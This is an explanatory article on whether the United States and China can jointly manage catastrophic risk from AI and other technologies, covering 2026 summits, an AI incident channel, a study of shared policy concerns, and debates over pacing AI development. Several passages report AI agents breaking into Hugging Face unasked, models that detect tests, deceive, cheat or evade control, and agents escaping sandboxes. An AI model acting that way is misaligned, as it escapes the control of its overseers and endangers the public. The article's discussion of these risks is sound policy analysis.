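# Can the United States and China manage their relationship to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced technology?

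## Catastrophic risk and the US-China relationship since 2015

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and most of its leading developers of artificial intelligence. Both have nuclear weapons and laboratories that can alter dangerous viruses. Since about 2015 the two governments have come to treat each other as rivals in trade, technology and military power. Officials and scholars in both countries disagree about whether the two can still manage dangers that neither can contain within its borders.

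Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or lasting damage to civilisation. Few events meet this threshold, but the Covid-19 pandemic did. The World Health Organization estimated that it led to about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A tariff war falls well below the threshold, and so does a collision between two warships, although a collision can start a conflict that reaches it.

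### How rivalry and technology combine

Some disasters can begin without hostility between the two countries, through an accident or an act of misuse whose effects cross borders. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza strain surfaced in northern China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. Its genes nearly matched those of strains from about 1950. A virus that had kept circulating would have mutated far more in a quarter of a century, so many virologists suspect a laboratory escape or a botched vaccine trial. Rivalry can make such an accident worse, because officials who expect the other side to exploit the news have a reason to withhold it, and a week's delay matters a great deal when a virus is spreading. The same problem would arise with a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it.

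An incident can also become a catastrophe if someone mistakes it for an attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five and correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Bad relations make this kind of error more likely because an officer who already expects an attack needs less evidence to believe in one. New technology creates more ambiguous events. Malicious software in a military command network could be ordinary spying, preparation for a strike, or an AI agent that has left its test environment, and the network's defenders may have very little time to work out which.

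Incentives can drive a race even when both sides understand the situation. Suppose that three more months of testing a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, would cut the chance of a disastrous release from 2 per cent to 1 per cent (the numbers are invented). The country that waits bears all the disadvantages of the delay. Its rival, which would also suffer in the disaster, gets part of the safety benefit without delaying and may also take the lead. Each government can therefore press on even if both would prefer that both wait. Donald Trump came close to stating this logic in September 2026, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

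These dangers call for different remedies. A telephone line might help during a false alarm but would not slow a race. To slow a race, each government needs some reason to believe that the other is also holding back, which is hard to establish when neither can inspect the other's laboratories. Reducing the danger from accidents requires early notice and good safety practice on both sides, which raises the awkward question of how much know-how one rival should share with another.

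### The forms engagement takes

Engagement, in the sense that matters for these dangers, is any deliberate contact meant to lower one that both countries share. Diplomats sort talks by who sits at the table. Track 1 talks involve officials only, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and Track 2 talks involve private experts only. The full range of contact is wider than talks, and runs roughly from the cheapest form to the most binding:

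- Leaders' statements put presidents on record. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, as Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reported, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) also described general language on nuclear risk, with no specific steps for putting it into practice.
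- Standing government talks bring officials together repeatedly on one subject. The newest are the AI Dialogue, which Trump and Xi set up in 2026 and which the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue.
- Warning lines let one government reach the other fast in an emergency. The incident channel, on which the two presidents agreed in September 2026, would do this for serious AI incidents.
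- Military safety talks deal with ships and aircraft that meet at close quarters. The two armed forces have a forum for them under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998. It is a typical confidence-building measure, a step that makes each side's conduct easier to predict without limiting its forces or technology.
- Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks allow people to try out ideas to which no government has to commit. A political dialogue in Beijing on 12 November 2026, which Anews (2026) reported from Chinese state media, brought American party representatives and business people together with Chinese agencies, think tanks and universities.
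- Scientific exchange covers students, visiting researchers and joint papers. A government agreement on science and technology has provided a framework for some of it since 1979.
- Company contacts include shared safety pledges as well as private meetings. In Seoul in 2024 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the same voluntary commitments on frontier models as OpenAI and Google.
- Parallel national rules need no agreement. Each government adopts a similar safeguard at home for its own reasons, for example a duty on firms that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.
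- Verified treaties combine a binding limit with verification, the means by which one side checks that the other is keeping its promise. Both countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, but they have never signed a two-way treaty limiting nuclear weapons.

### From Made in China 2025 to the summits of 2026

In May 2015 China's State Council published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for ten sectors that included robotics, aircraft, information technology and advanced medicines. One of its goals was for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2025. Chinese planners presented it as a way out of low-wage manufacturing, while many American officials saw it as a state-funded campaign to displace foreign firms from advanced industries. Relations were still good enough in September 2015 for Xi Jinping and Barack Obama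 to reach an agreement on commercial cyber-espionage.

The first Trump administration acted on the more pessimistic view. On 6 July 2018 it imposed a 25 per cent tariff on Chinese goods worth $34 billion a year. China retaliated the same day, and the two governments kept adding tariffs until they signed a partial deal in January 2020.

By then the dispute had spread well beyond trade. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the telecoms company Huawei, at the United States' request. China detained two Canadians within days. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to sell to it.

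The pandemic did more harm to ordinary contact between the two countries than the tariffs had. Each government blamed the other for the virus or for the response to it. In March 2020 Washington capped the number of Chinese staff at five of China's state media outlets, and Beijing expelled American reporters from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*. In July the United States closed China's consulate in Houston, and China closed the American one in Chengdu. Trump also ended the Fulbright exchange programme with mainland China and Hong Kong that month. These measures bear directly on catastrophic risk because each country relies heavily on reporters, consular staff and scholars to learn what is happening in the other.

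In August 2022 China suspended several sets of talks with the United States over Taiwan. On 7 October the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Washington had previously targeted individual companies rather than a whole field of technology. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. The administration tightened its chip controls that October, four weeks before Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November. The two leaders agreed to resume military contacts and to hold government talks on AI, which began in Geneva in May 2024. A friendlier summit again coincided with stricter technology rules in 2026.

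The worst trade fight of the period came in between. By mid-April 2025 American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 per cent. Rare earths gave China more leverage than tariffs did. It refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in magnets for motors, missiles and much else, and that April it began to require export licences for seven of them. A first truce in May cut the tariffs sharply, but in October Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. The two presidents eased the dispute at a meeting in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Trump lowered tariffs by ten percentage points, and each side suspended its newest export restrictions for a year.

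The Busan truce made possible an unusual run of meetings. Trump went to Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a page from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first of their kind under the Trump administration.

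Most American analysts were unimpressed. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counted few major new deals and judged that strategic competition remained unchanged. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, thought in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Xi was trying to prolong the trade truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls. If that is right, the friendly tone in May is poor evidence that Chinese aims have changed. Xi could still have wanted the AI talks for their own sake, since a government can seek a longer trade truce and also worry about AI accidents.

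Xi paid a state visit to Washington in late September, where he and Trump agreed on the incident channel. The two summits also produced a Board of Trade to work out tariff cuts on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. Ahead of the next meeting on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China", The Straits Times reported.

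The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, lasted about an hour. Trump spoke of his "very special relationship" with Xi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Nine days earlier, Bessent had similarly spoken of keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. Such statements do not oblige anyone to build, test or disclose anything in a particular way.

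Relations between the US and Chinese leaders improved somewhat in 2026, while restrictions on technology tightened. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Through remote access, a company can rent computing power in another country without importing a chip. Two Chinese ministries objected to the rules, Global Times reported.

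Beijing has also been tightening its controls. It announced export restrictions on certain legged robots, their key components and their software from 29 December, and Reuters expected restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products to follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investor site. Three American agencies warned companies that they could lose their assets under new Chinese regulations if they complied with American sanctions or export controls. Washington also complains that China has not eased rare-earth supplies as promised, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The presidents plan to meet for a fourth time at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the truce expires.

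George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that both governments are starting with farm goods because that trade is relatively easy to advance, while AI and chip controls are contentious. They hope that trust will follow. His explanation is plausible, and trust may follow. But the products that leaders find hardest to discuss overlap heavily with those that could do catastrophic harm, so progress on soybeans is weak evidence of progress on the dangerous products.

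The thaw also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, there would never be a problem. He meant it as a compliment, but it could worry anyone planning a warning system that has to work for decades. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai was more reassuring. He told Global Times that Republican losses in the November midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China, though the approach of Trump's successor remains unknown.

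### Measuring the decline

Summits are a poor guide to the underlying relationship, but yearly data on student numbers and public opinion help. The student numbers come from Open Doors, a survey by the Institute of International Education. Its *OD China Fact Sheet 2025* (2026) has the longer run of figures, and *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (Childs, 2026) adds the newest count of Chinese students. The opinion figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026), which drew on a March poll of 3,507 American adults, and from *Americans' Views of China Are Shifting* (2026), Financial Radars' summary of Pew's results.

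| Series | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| American students in China | 11,639 (2018/19) | 1,749 (2023/24) |
| Chinese students in the United States | 372,532 (2019/20) | 254,458 (2025/26) |
| Americans with a favourable view of China | 14% (2023, the low point) | 27% (March 2026) |
| Americans who call China an enemy | 42% (2024) | 28% (2026) |

The first row shows an 85 per cent fall in the number of Americans studying in China. Closed borders explain the low of 211 in 2021/22, but not why so few have gone back since. American study abroad as a whole has recovered to about 300,000 students a year, yet in 2023/24 only about 0.6 per cent of them went to China, which ranked thirtieth among destinations. Part of the reason may be that students fear for their later careers. Rosie Levine, who directs the US-China Education Trust, told The PIE News that she knew of no clear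 evidence that time in China hurts an applicant's chances of a security clearance. But students avoid China "out of 'an abundance of caution'", she said, while the government cannot hire enough people with first-hand experience of the country.

The number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen by about a third and was still falling in 2025/26, by 4 per cent on the year before. In 2023/24 there were almost 160 Chinese students in the United States for every American student in China, though the two counts differ somewhat. The count of Americans covers only study for academic credit, while the count of Chinese students includes graduates on work placements. Still, far more young Chinese have lived in the United States than young Americans have in China, and Americans who can interpret Chinese politics from experience will probably remain scarce for years.

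American opinion of China has improved since 2023, which complicates any account of steady decline. The favourable share has almost doubled, but from a very low base, and 71 per cent of Americans still hold an unfavourable view. Only 17 per cent have confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs, as Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026) reported from the same poll, and 60 per cent lack confidence in Trump's handling of China. The improvement began before the summits of 2026, so those meetings cannot have started it. A public that no longer sees China as an enemy gives a president more room to sign an agreement, but it does not replace the students, reporters and officials who used to know the other country at first hand.

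## The case for engagement, from narrow talks to binding limits

People who favour engagement start from much the same argument but disagree about how much engagement the danger requires. Most want narrow talks, in which officials and experts share warnings and working methods on a few common dangers without addressing the rest of the rivalry. Others, including some people who build frontier models, think the two governments must also agree to limit how fast the technology advances.

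### Shared danger without shared trust

Analysts at the Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), put that argument into a heading: "Mutual self-interest required, not mutual trust". The institute is a liberal one in Washington, and its analysts were writing shortly before the September summit. They wanted the two governments to start talking about slowing AI down, but the same reasoning supports more modest talks. Spelled out, it makes four claims:

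1. Some dangers would hurt both countries.
2. Neither government can remove those dangers by acting alone.
3. The two can discuss them usefully without trusting each other on trade, Taiwan or anything else.
4. Such discussion changes what laboratories, companies or armed forces go on to do.

An engineered virus is the clearest case of a danger to both countries, since it would not stay in the one that released it. The AI dangers are more speculative. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed attacks on infrastructure, help for people building bioweapons, and AI agents that slip out of control. The last of these has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to, though no one was hurt. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, pointed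 out that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

Claims about Beijing's interest in engagement are partly guesswork. Analysts at the Center for American Progress reason that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that a rogue AI causing chaos across the country would threaten its rule. Xi's public calls for keeping AI under human control fit that reading, but also several others. Even a danger to both countries can hurt one more than the other, and a government that expects its rival to suffer more has a reason to wait or to ask for something in return for cooperating.

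Neither government can remove the danger alone, but each could reduce it a good deal without any talks. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run them. American rules on American companies do not prevent the misuse of those models, and Beijing cannot make a laboratory in San Francisco more careful. The same American analysts suspect that Beijing worries most about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, Washington could provide much of the remedy itself. Chinese state television made this point in a commentary, asking why the United States should not investigate its own companies first.

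The United States and China can share technical methods without trusting each other, but warnings and assurances depend much more on trust. If Chinese researchers publish a way of testing whether a model can help design a toxin, American researchers can run the test themselves to check that it works. An assurance that a cyberattack was an accident helps only if the other side believes it. The agenda is also a problem, because either of two complaints could easily take up a two-day meeting. American officials accuse Chinese companies of improper distillation, which means training a model cheaply on the outputs of a rival's better one, and Chinese officials object to American controls on chips.

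Supporters of talks mostly try to show that agreement is possible, and they give the least attention to the claim that talks change conduct. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has suggested one way talks could do so. She thinks the United States can influence China a great deal by honestly showing what it observes and what it is doing about it, and that the Hugging Face attack is the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control could look like. After a technical briefing on the attack, a Chinese regulator might start testing for things it had not tested for before. This is plausible and requires no promise from anyone, but it is mostly untested at government level because the AI Dialogue is so new.

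### What the two countries' documents have in common

Shared concerns would give talks between the two countries a starting point. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such concerns in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, reading 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish when they release a model. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people rather than foreigners.

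The researchers went through each document line by line and tagged every relevant passage by the risk it described, the governance method it proposed, or both. They used an adapted version of AGORA, a classification scheme for AI policy documents that Toner's centre developed, and tagged 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones. Two of the researchers then independently rated how far the countries' positions on each topic overlapped, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a rating. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different views.

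| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable performance | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; new rules and institutions |
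| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The findings are promising, as the researchers said, but the two governments agree most on ordinary product quality. Both want a chatbot to work reliably and to tell its users what they are dealing with, which has little bearing on catastrophe. Most of what does bear on it comes under "dangerous capabilities", where the overlap was only moderate.

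Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement on chemical and biological weapons, although Americans raised the subject more often. A Chinese standards committee mentioned these weapons in a 2024 draft of its AI safety standard but dropped the reference from a later draft. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for hazardous chemicals, but it classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials were asking how much an AI system would add to what an attacker could already find online. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a list of forbidden substances and still fail the American one. Both countries worried about AI that writes malicious software. Chinese authors showed some concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but Americans discussed this far more.

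There are similar gaps between the two countries' methods of governance. Both were moving towards some form of registration for powerful models, but their rules covered different things, which may make registration a weaker basis for a deal than it sounds. The American reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the Chinese filing rule covered services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people. Companies in the two countries also differed on outside audits. American companies had promised independent evaluation as a good thing in itself, whereas a white paper from the Chinese company Alibaba treated it as a fallback for firms that could not test their own systems.

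The weak ratings matter for anyone who hopes for binding limits. In AGORA, controls on inputs such as data and computing power would include a cap on the computing power used in training. Disclosure of information is close to what a warning system needs. The researchers mostly found that the two countries think differently about both input controls and disclosure.

Documents show what institutions say about AI, but institutions often do something else. Siddiqui and colleagues accept much of this objection. They warn that documents may not show how officials apply a rule, that the texts kept changing during the study, and that common ground on a topic does not make it the most valuable one to discuss. They also relied on discussion rather than a statistical measure of agreement between coders, so a reader cannot tell how often coders initially rated the same passages differently.

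The sample is also outdated. It dates from April 2024, and 161 of its 189 American passages come from federal executive bodies. Many of these are from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The team's policy version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), was released the same day.

Events since then show that a government can do more than its statements suggest, as well as less. The Trump administration has talked mainly about deregulation and dominance. Yet in 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, its export controls took two models from the American company Anthropic off the market for several weeks, and officials' findings forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. An analysis of the administration's speeches would have underestimated how far it was willing to restrain American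 companies. The study is best read as a list of topics that negotiators could raise in 2024 without misunderstanding each other, and parts of that list are now out of date.

### Why terrorists and test methods usually come first

In the policy version, Siddiqui and colleagues left out topics that either government would find too sensitive or that touched on existing disputes. The remaining topics for officials were mainly how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep dangerous models from terrorists, criminal gangs and other non-state actors. Other advocates of narrow talks have reached a similar shortlist.

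Non-state actors are an attractive topic because neither government gains when a terrorist group acquires a weapon, and keeping a model away from such a group doesn't weaken either country's army or companies. Both countries stressed in their documents the need to protect model weights from theft, so the study's recommendation rested on some common ground. Washington seems to agree, since the agenda for the talks that Bessent previewed in late August 2026 reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models from non-state actors.

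Open models make an agreement on non-state actors harder to negotiate. A terrorist would need considerable skill to steal the weights of a closed American model, but anyone with an internet connection can download a published Chinese one, and China has made open models a centrepiece of its AI strategy. A serious agreement would eventually have to address which models a company may publish. Some observers thought Xi was hinting at possible restrictions when he called for AI to be "secure and controllable", but the phrase alone is weak evidence of that.

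Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told a meeting at the Brookings Institution in October that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side to restraint, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper, though the speakers it quoted were American. Sheehan mentioned systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make a dangerous model look safe. He also asked how to build sandboxes, the sealed computing environments developers use for tests, that would contain the models inside. Engineers in both countries need to solve both problems. Better sandboxes do not make models more capable, although some tests of dangerous skills could teach those skills.

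Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, proposed at the same meeting that the two governments begin with "selective sharing", exchanging limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and adding to it over time. He also thought official talks mattered because Chinese participants need approval from the top. Sheehan described the likely result as "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition, and nobody at the meeting seems to have promised much more.

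The incident channel's limits are another reason to prioritize test methods. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin, observed that such a channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and argued that the natural next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for pre-release testing is a step toward that, and learning how the other side tests a model is easier than agreeing on what happens when one fails.

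The Center for American Progress proposed a longer list of measures for September: an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, a regular working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. Trump and Xi agreed that month on the incident channel and on continuing talks. Of the remaining proposals, open publication is the most interesting, because the analysts think it could work even if only one country complied. If American companies published their best control techniques and Chinese developers built them into open models, people everywhere would be somewhat safer. The proposal assumes that control techniques give no lasting competitive advantage, which is debatable because a company that can control its agents can also sell them for more valuable work.

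### Why some advocates want limits on development

Those who find narrow talks insufficient mainly object that a company may still release a dangerous model, even if these exchanges fully succeed and engineers in both countries learn to recognise one. Better tests help only if developers wait for the results and act on them, and a company that expects its rival to release next month has a strong reason not to.

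In July 2026 this view gained support from within the AI industry. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including some chief executives and chief scientists, had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By September more than 1,300 people had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories fear that AI systems will soon do much of the research that produces better AI systems, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

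The letter's signatories made a cautious request. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but left open what those tools would be. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", a line Reece (2026) singled out on his blog. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the letter and would have gone further, stressed that it sought preparation for future coordination rather than a slower pace now.

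The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the developers looked to governments because no single company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a similar problem among the companies, and the same logic can keep two governments racing when both would rather wait. Narrow talks don't change those incentives, but an agreed limit could if each side could tell whether the other was complying.

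Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not derive this forecast from a published model.

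He also tried to answer an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the time. He wrote that the objection was sound in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

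His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The steps need not come in that order.

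Amodei wants to begin with narrow agreements with China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he suggested a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and mandatory pre-release tests for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a system pursues the aims its makers intend). A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be hard to check. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and still wanted to keep export controls on China.

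He says that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits with China, but the disaster he describes could arrive within one year. He might answer that evaluators and coordination among democracies would protect against it in the early years. They might if the danger came from American companies, but they would do little about an equally capable Chinese system. The American lead may also be hard to widen. China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The gap in practice can still be larger than the gap in benchmark scores.

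Amodei is also an interested party. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but noted that Anthropic was currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be proposing a speed limit to protect that lead. Chinese officials have even more reason to suspect this, since he would slow their companies while continuing to deny them chips. But his motives do not settle whether the danger is real, and other insiders who share his view work for his competitors. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

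One group of researchers would go well beyond a speed limit and has drafted the full text of an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computing power used in AI training, tracked specialised chips and banned research that could bring superintelligence closer. The researchers acknowledge that the world would give up some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and the agreement would create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider an unrestrained race more dangerous. Their case therefore depends heavily on how likely one thinks disaster is without an agreement, and someone who puts that chance at one in a thousand would consider the sacrifices far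 too great.

The Toda Peace Institute makes a different criticism of Amodei, arguing that dangers of this size cannot be left to a coalition of democracies. It wants a United Nations process on verification, followed by a body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body would have a better claim to speak for countries that build no frontier models but would suffer from their misuse. But Washington and Beijing would have to accept outside authority over their most prized industry, which looks harder than a deal between the two.

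### How likely is a bargain?

Chan supports the talks, but he told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was similarly cautious at the Brookings meeting. He said that the two countries see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data that arms control requires. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. In September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

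Some critics think treaties are the wrong instrument. An analysis from the US National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argued that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that draws on chips, factories, talent and energy. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains the similar argument that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI that matches human abilities across the board, but it also proposes alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. The poor fit is a good argument against copying a missile treaty, but a weaker one against requiring tests before models are released or capping training runs, because negotiators would count chips and computing power instead of weapons.

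Advocates of limits can reasonably reply to Chan that whether two governments will sign an agreement depends partly on what they come to believe, and beliefs about AI changed quickly in 2026. The Center for American Progress noted that an administration hostile to regulation had built what amounted to a secret licensing system for frontier models within a few months. The Center also observed that Bessent had ruled out a pause because he assumed China would never join one. It wrote that an optimist could infer that Chinese cooperation would change his mind, and a pessimist that nothing would. It added that groups able to design pacing mechanisms may not bother until a government shows interest. If so, officials who cite the lack of workable designs as a reason not to negotiate are discouraging the work that would produce them.

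In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, an American research group, take a position that holds even if Chan is right. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks. They would have the United States decide in advance what level of automated AI research would be dangerous, develop ways to verify agreements between rivals, and prepare for diplomacy while extending its lead. If automated research passed the threshold, companies would have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest work to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing systems. Most of this is worth doing whether or not a treaty follows. It is also close to what the signatories of the July letter requested, so Chan's forecast does little to weaken the signatories' case.

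This is a bigger problem for anyone counting on a treaty to arrive in time. Diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which dealt with substances that chemists already knew how to detect. Amodei's worst fears concern the next year. A shock could shorten the negotiations, but it is uncomfortable to rely on a plan that needs a disaster to start.

The two camps still disagree about whether narrow talks lead to limits or replace them. The two countries can't cap a dangerous capability until both have defined it and learned to measure it, so exchanges on testing lay some of the groundwork for a treaty. But these exchanges can also give leaders something to announce while the race continues. Before the September meeting, Reuters reported an American proposal to ask AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks.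 The Center for American Progress considered the proposal inadequate. An early sign that talks are leading to limits would be either government agreeing to delay the release of a model that fails a test both accept.

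## The case for keeping ahead and conceding little

Many American officials and analysts think the safest course is to stay well ahead of China in AI and give up little to get an agreement. They mostly accept that a rogue AI system or an engineered virus would threaten both countries. But they doubt Beijing fears those dangers more than falling further behind, and they expect it to use any negotiation to close the gap.

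### A lead instead of a promise

Chris McGuire made this case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, just before the Beijing summit of May 2026. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later led AI policy towards China on Joe Biden's National Security Council. He agrees that the two countries will eventually have to cooperate to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but he thinks China currently sees safety talks as a way to get technology.

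His main evidence is the Geneva meeting of 2024. He writes that Washington sent technical experts to describe the shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about American limits on chip sales. Four people who attended gave a similar account to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". But McGuire and Sullivan both served on the American side, and a Chinese diplomat could reply that chip controls were a fair subject for a meeting about AI.

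In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that a treaty would restrain only the United States, because the law would make American companies comply while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They want the United States to deny China the technology as broadly as possible and to advance "as quickly as possible". They cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles as one precedent, but they also say that the other parties knew about those breaches and lacked the will to respond. The example is therefore better evidence of weak enforcement than of successful concealment.

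McGuire thinks an AI arms control treaty could become possible once China concludes that it cannot catch up. He bases this on Cold War history in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on the day of the September summit. Most of the treaties that limited American and Soviet strategic weapons came when the two sides were roughly equal. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles favoured the United States, requiring the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted those terms, McGuire argues, because he had decided that his country could not afford to keep racing. McGuire found no case in which a country that was behind but still hoped to win accepted limits on a critical technology.

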